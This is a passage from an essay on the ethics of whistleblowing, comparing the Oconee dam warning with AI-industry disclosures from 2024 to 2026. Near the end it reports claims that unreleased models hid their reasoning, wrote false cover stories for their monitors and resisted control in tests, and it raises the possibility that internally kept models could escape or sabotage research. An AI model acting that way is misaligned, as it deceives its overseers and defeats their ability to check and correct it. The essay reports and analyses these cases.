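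Criscione had never worked on Oconee. He wrote that he knew about it from a "cursory review" of the agency's files and that some of his claims were conjecture. He copied in the engineers who had worked on it so that they could correct him. This is a good practical answer to Rahul Sagar's worry that a leaker sees only part of the picture, because Criscione's readers knew which claims were uncertain and whom to ask.

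### Judging the Oconee warning

A 1 in 163 chance is far below "more likely than not", so Criscione's warning does not meet the strict reading. But the risk was high by the NRC's own standards. The yearly chance of a dam failure was nearly three times the agency's goal for core damage from all causes, and a flood would hit three reactors at once.

The size of the harm is harder to estimate than the probability. The obvious comparison is the Fukushima meltdowns of 2011, where radiation killed very few people, if any, but officials have linked more than 2,000 deaths to the evacuation and the hardship that followed. If a flood at Oconee had led to 2,000 deaths, the expected harm over the 22 years would have been about 12 deaths. If Criscione's letter removed a tenth of that risk by speeding up or improving the work, it saved about 1.2 lives in expectation.

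It may have removed much less. Lochbaum (2017), in *Nuclear Regulatory Crusader*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, says that in June 2010 the NRC had already secretly required Duke, Oconee's owner, to take more than a dozen measures. So the agency was acting, though slowly, and some of the improvements would have come anyway. Criscione would reply that secrecy made the agency slow, since without public pressure it heard mainly from Duke.

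The disclosure could also have helped someone attack the dam, which was the NRC's main defence of its secrecy. Its spokesman said that critics lacked the full context. Criscione answered that if the dam was vulnerable to attack, the agency should have protected it instead of just keeping quiet. HuffPost's *Flood Threat To Nuclear Plants Covered Up By Regulators, NRC Whistleblower Claims* quotes an anonymous NRC engineer as saying that the Department of Homeland Security had approved releasing Perkins's whole study. The NRC said it had worked with that department on the redactions.

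The critics seem right about the failure rate, which wouldn't help an attacker. Their case is weaker for details of how a flood would unfold. In November 2024 NRC staff replaced Criscione's email on the agency's website with a redacted version that still gives the failure rate but omits how long the reactors would take to melt down and the containment buildings to fail. Graded disclosure would withhold about the same details, which suggests that Criscione revealed slightly more than he needed to, though he sent the email to people with a good reason to see it.

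The NRC and Duke maintained that the plant was safe. In 2017 the NRC reported that it had acted properly and that the risk from dam floods was very small. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2017), which handles disclosures by federal employees, called these findings reasonable, but said Criscione and other experts had raised serious concerns about them.

Criscione received a minor reprimand for the missing stamp and then faced a much more serious investigation. According to Lochbaum, the inspector general's office told Criscione to resign or face referral to the Department of Justice. He stayed, and the department declined to prosecute because it found no federal offence. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Reaches Settlement with Nuclear Regulatory Commission OIG in Whistleblower Retaliation Case* (2020) reports that the inspector general's office settled his complaint for $15,000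 while denying any wrongdoing.

The NRC has since renewed Oconee's licences, so the reactors may run into the 2050s. If the old failure rate were still correct, the chance of the dam failing between 2012 and 2054 would be about 1 in 85. Criscione's warning will therefore probably look like a false alarm, whether or not he was right about the risk. He seems to have understood this when he told HuffPost about a reservoir in Missouri that burst in December 2005 and destroyed a campsite he knew well. He said that if an engineer had gone to the press a month earlier and got the reservoir's faulty sensors fixed, that engineer would have known only that he had wrecked his career.

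### OpenAI in 2024

Boisjoly could name the joint that might fail, and Criscione could name the dam. AI insiders have mostly warned of much larger disasters, in much less specific terms.

The best-known example is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published on 4 June 2024. Of its 13 signatories, 11 were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. The letter lists risks ranging from worsening inequality to human extinction, but it reveals no secrets and mentions no particular model, test or decision.

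Its fourth proposal does cover breaches of confidence. It asks companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share "risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed". The signatories accept that staff shouldn't release such information unnecessarily, and that once a company has an adequate anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent expert body, staff should use it first. Until then, they say, employees should stay free to go public.

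This rule about channels fills a gap, because De George's advice to exhaust the internal channels is of little use to someone whose employer has no good ones. But the letter doesn't say how large or how likely a risk must be. "Risk-related" could cover both a biased hiring tool and an engineered plague. The letter also leaves unclear when a process has "failed", since a board that hears an employee out and disagrees with her may have done its job. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff, but a hotline run by the company provides only part of what the letter asks for.

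Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, had left OpenAI that April because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise in writing never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

His refusal to sign revealed nothing, so it was not a breach of confidence, and it kept him free to speak. A fear of leaks can justify a duty to keep a company's secrets, but not a promise not to criticise the company, which also covers opinions based entirely on public facts. After Vox reported the terms in May 2024, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares and that the company had never carried it out. OpenAI dropped the clause and released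 most former employees from it. Whoever gave Vox the documents probably broke a confidence, but it is hard to see how anyone could misuse the wording of an exit agreement. No other AI disclosure discussed here had such a clear effect.

Kokotajlo did reveal one specific fact when he told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model in India without waiting for approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft denied this at first, then confirmed that it had run small tests before the board reviewed them. The danger was slight, since an early chatbot wasn't going to kill thousands of people, and the tests were over by the time he spoke. The disclosure gave competitors and criminals almost nothing they could use. It was useful because it showed that a company could ignore the board, which would matter much more with a dangerous model.

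The case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024 for an alleged leak, is less clear. He said he had shared a document about preparing for very advanced AI with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything he thought sensitive. He said that when he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said that he had earlier sent board members a memo about weak protection against foreign spies, and that managers had cited it as a reason for firing him. OpenAI said that his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal, and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

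His memo to the board was the kind of internal report De George asks for, and it needed no further justification. If the document for outside researchers contained confidential material, sharing it was a breach, but it was hardly whistleblowing, because he wanted advice and wasn't trying to expose anything. Even if the theft of a powerful model would be a disaster, the document as he describes it gave nobody the means to prevent one. Outsiders haven't seen the document, so they can't tell whether OpenAI overreacted.

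### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that his argument was narrower than this phrase suggests. Coxon called the safety work inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, rather than fake. He said that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone.

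Coxon's statement contained no confidential facts. The public learned from it what one well-placed person believed, and his resignation showed that he meant it. If he had leaked documents on the same grounds, his case would have been weak, because he named no decision that a regulator could examine or reverse.

The most prominent answer from inside Anthropic was more informative than the resignation. Evan Hubinger, whose high estimate of extinction risk is mentioned above, wrote the next day that Coxon was right. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". This was a personal post, not an official reply, but it was still a fairly specific admission by the person leading the relevant work, and he made it under his own name while keeping his job. Leaking a memo with the same admission would now add very little.

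The November 2026 Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) comes much closer to a breach. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff disagreed about whether the problem could be fixed, and some thought the companies should stop training new models.

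Some of this was already public, since both companies had publicized mathematical results from unreleased models. The internal test results were not, and employees who described them were almost certainly sharing something their employers wanted kept private. Some of the sources worked elsewhere and may have broken no promise. But the employees gave only a summary, and nothing in the article would help someone steal a model or get around its safeguards.

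The reported test results resemble the eroded O-rings. Nobody wants a model to deceive the people who check it, so even a harmless case is evidence that its developers don't fully understand it. The comparison has limits, because Thiokol's engineers had photographs and temperatures, while readers of the article have no test record, model names or dates. They can't tell whether the models misbehaved once in a thousand runs or most of the time, and they can't judge the sources' motives. The number of sources partly makes up for this, since it's much less likely that two dozen people are all mistaken or bitter than that one person is.

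OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. It said it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security, so the article did not cause that delay.

Anthropic's reply also points to a way the disclosure could backfire. If the article lowered the chance of extinction by one in 10 million, it would save 820 lives in expectation, or about 34 for each of two dozen sources. But public alarm about releases might lead the companies to keep their best models for themselves. The models could still escape or sabotage research from the inside, and outside experts could no longer examine them. If that result is more likely, the expected gain becomes a loss. The sources could have reduced this danger by talking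 more about how the companies use the models internally and less about whether to release them.

### Which warnings pass

In the table, "breach" means that someone received confidential information they were not permitted to have. In cases without a breach, the verdict is on whether the same evidence would have justified one.

| Warning | Breach? | Strict reading | Expected-harm reading | Precautionary reading |
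|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boisjoly's 1985 memo | No | Only if judged over dozens of flights | Yes | Yes |
| A call to Aldrich the night before launch, which nobody made | Minor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Perkins's letter | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| Criscione's letter to Congress | Yes | No | Probably | Yes, apart from a few details |
| The 2024 open letter | No | No | Not shown | No |
| Kokotajlo's refusal to sign | No | No | Not shown | No |
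| Kokotajlo on Microsoft's tests | Probably | No | Arguable | Arguable |
| Aschenbrenner's shared document | Disputed | No | Not shown | Doubtful |
| Coxon's resignation | No | No | Not shown | No |
| The Axios sources | Yes, for some | No | Arguable | Probably, for a summary |

A "no" beside the open letter, Kokotajlo's refusal or Coxon's resignation means only that a general fear of AI, even a well-founded one, would not have justified handing over documents. It is not a criticism of the people involved, none of whom asked anyone to excuse a breach.

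The strict reading would have forbidden the call to Aldrich, which might have saved seven lives. Requiring a better-than-even chance of disaster makes sense only if a false alarm does about as much harm as a missed warning, and a needless call to Aldrich would have delayed a launch by only a day or two. That difference counts against the strict reading even though a rule has to be judged by all the cases it covers and most warnings about a 1% risk come before a safe flight.

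The expected-harm verdicts depend surprisingly little on how many people were at risk. Challenger is the strongest case even though it had a crew of only seven, and the weakest cases involve everyone on Earth. Thiokol's engineers knew who could stop the launch and had good reason to think he would. It is much less clear who could act on Coxon's warning or what they would do. Because nobody can estimate the warning's effect, multiplying it by eight billion lives doesn't give a better answer than multiplying seven lives by 80%.

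On the precautionary reading, the AI insiders could have given a better warning without revealing a greater danger. For example, one of the Axios sources could have told a regulator that a particular model had hidden its reasoning in a test on a given date, and that the company planned to let it help train its successor in January. The regulator could then have asked for the test record immediately.
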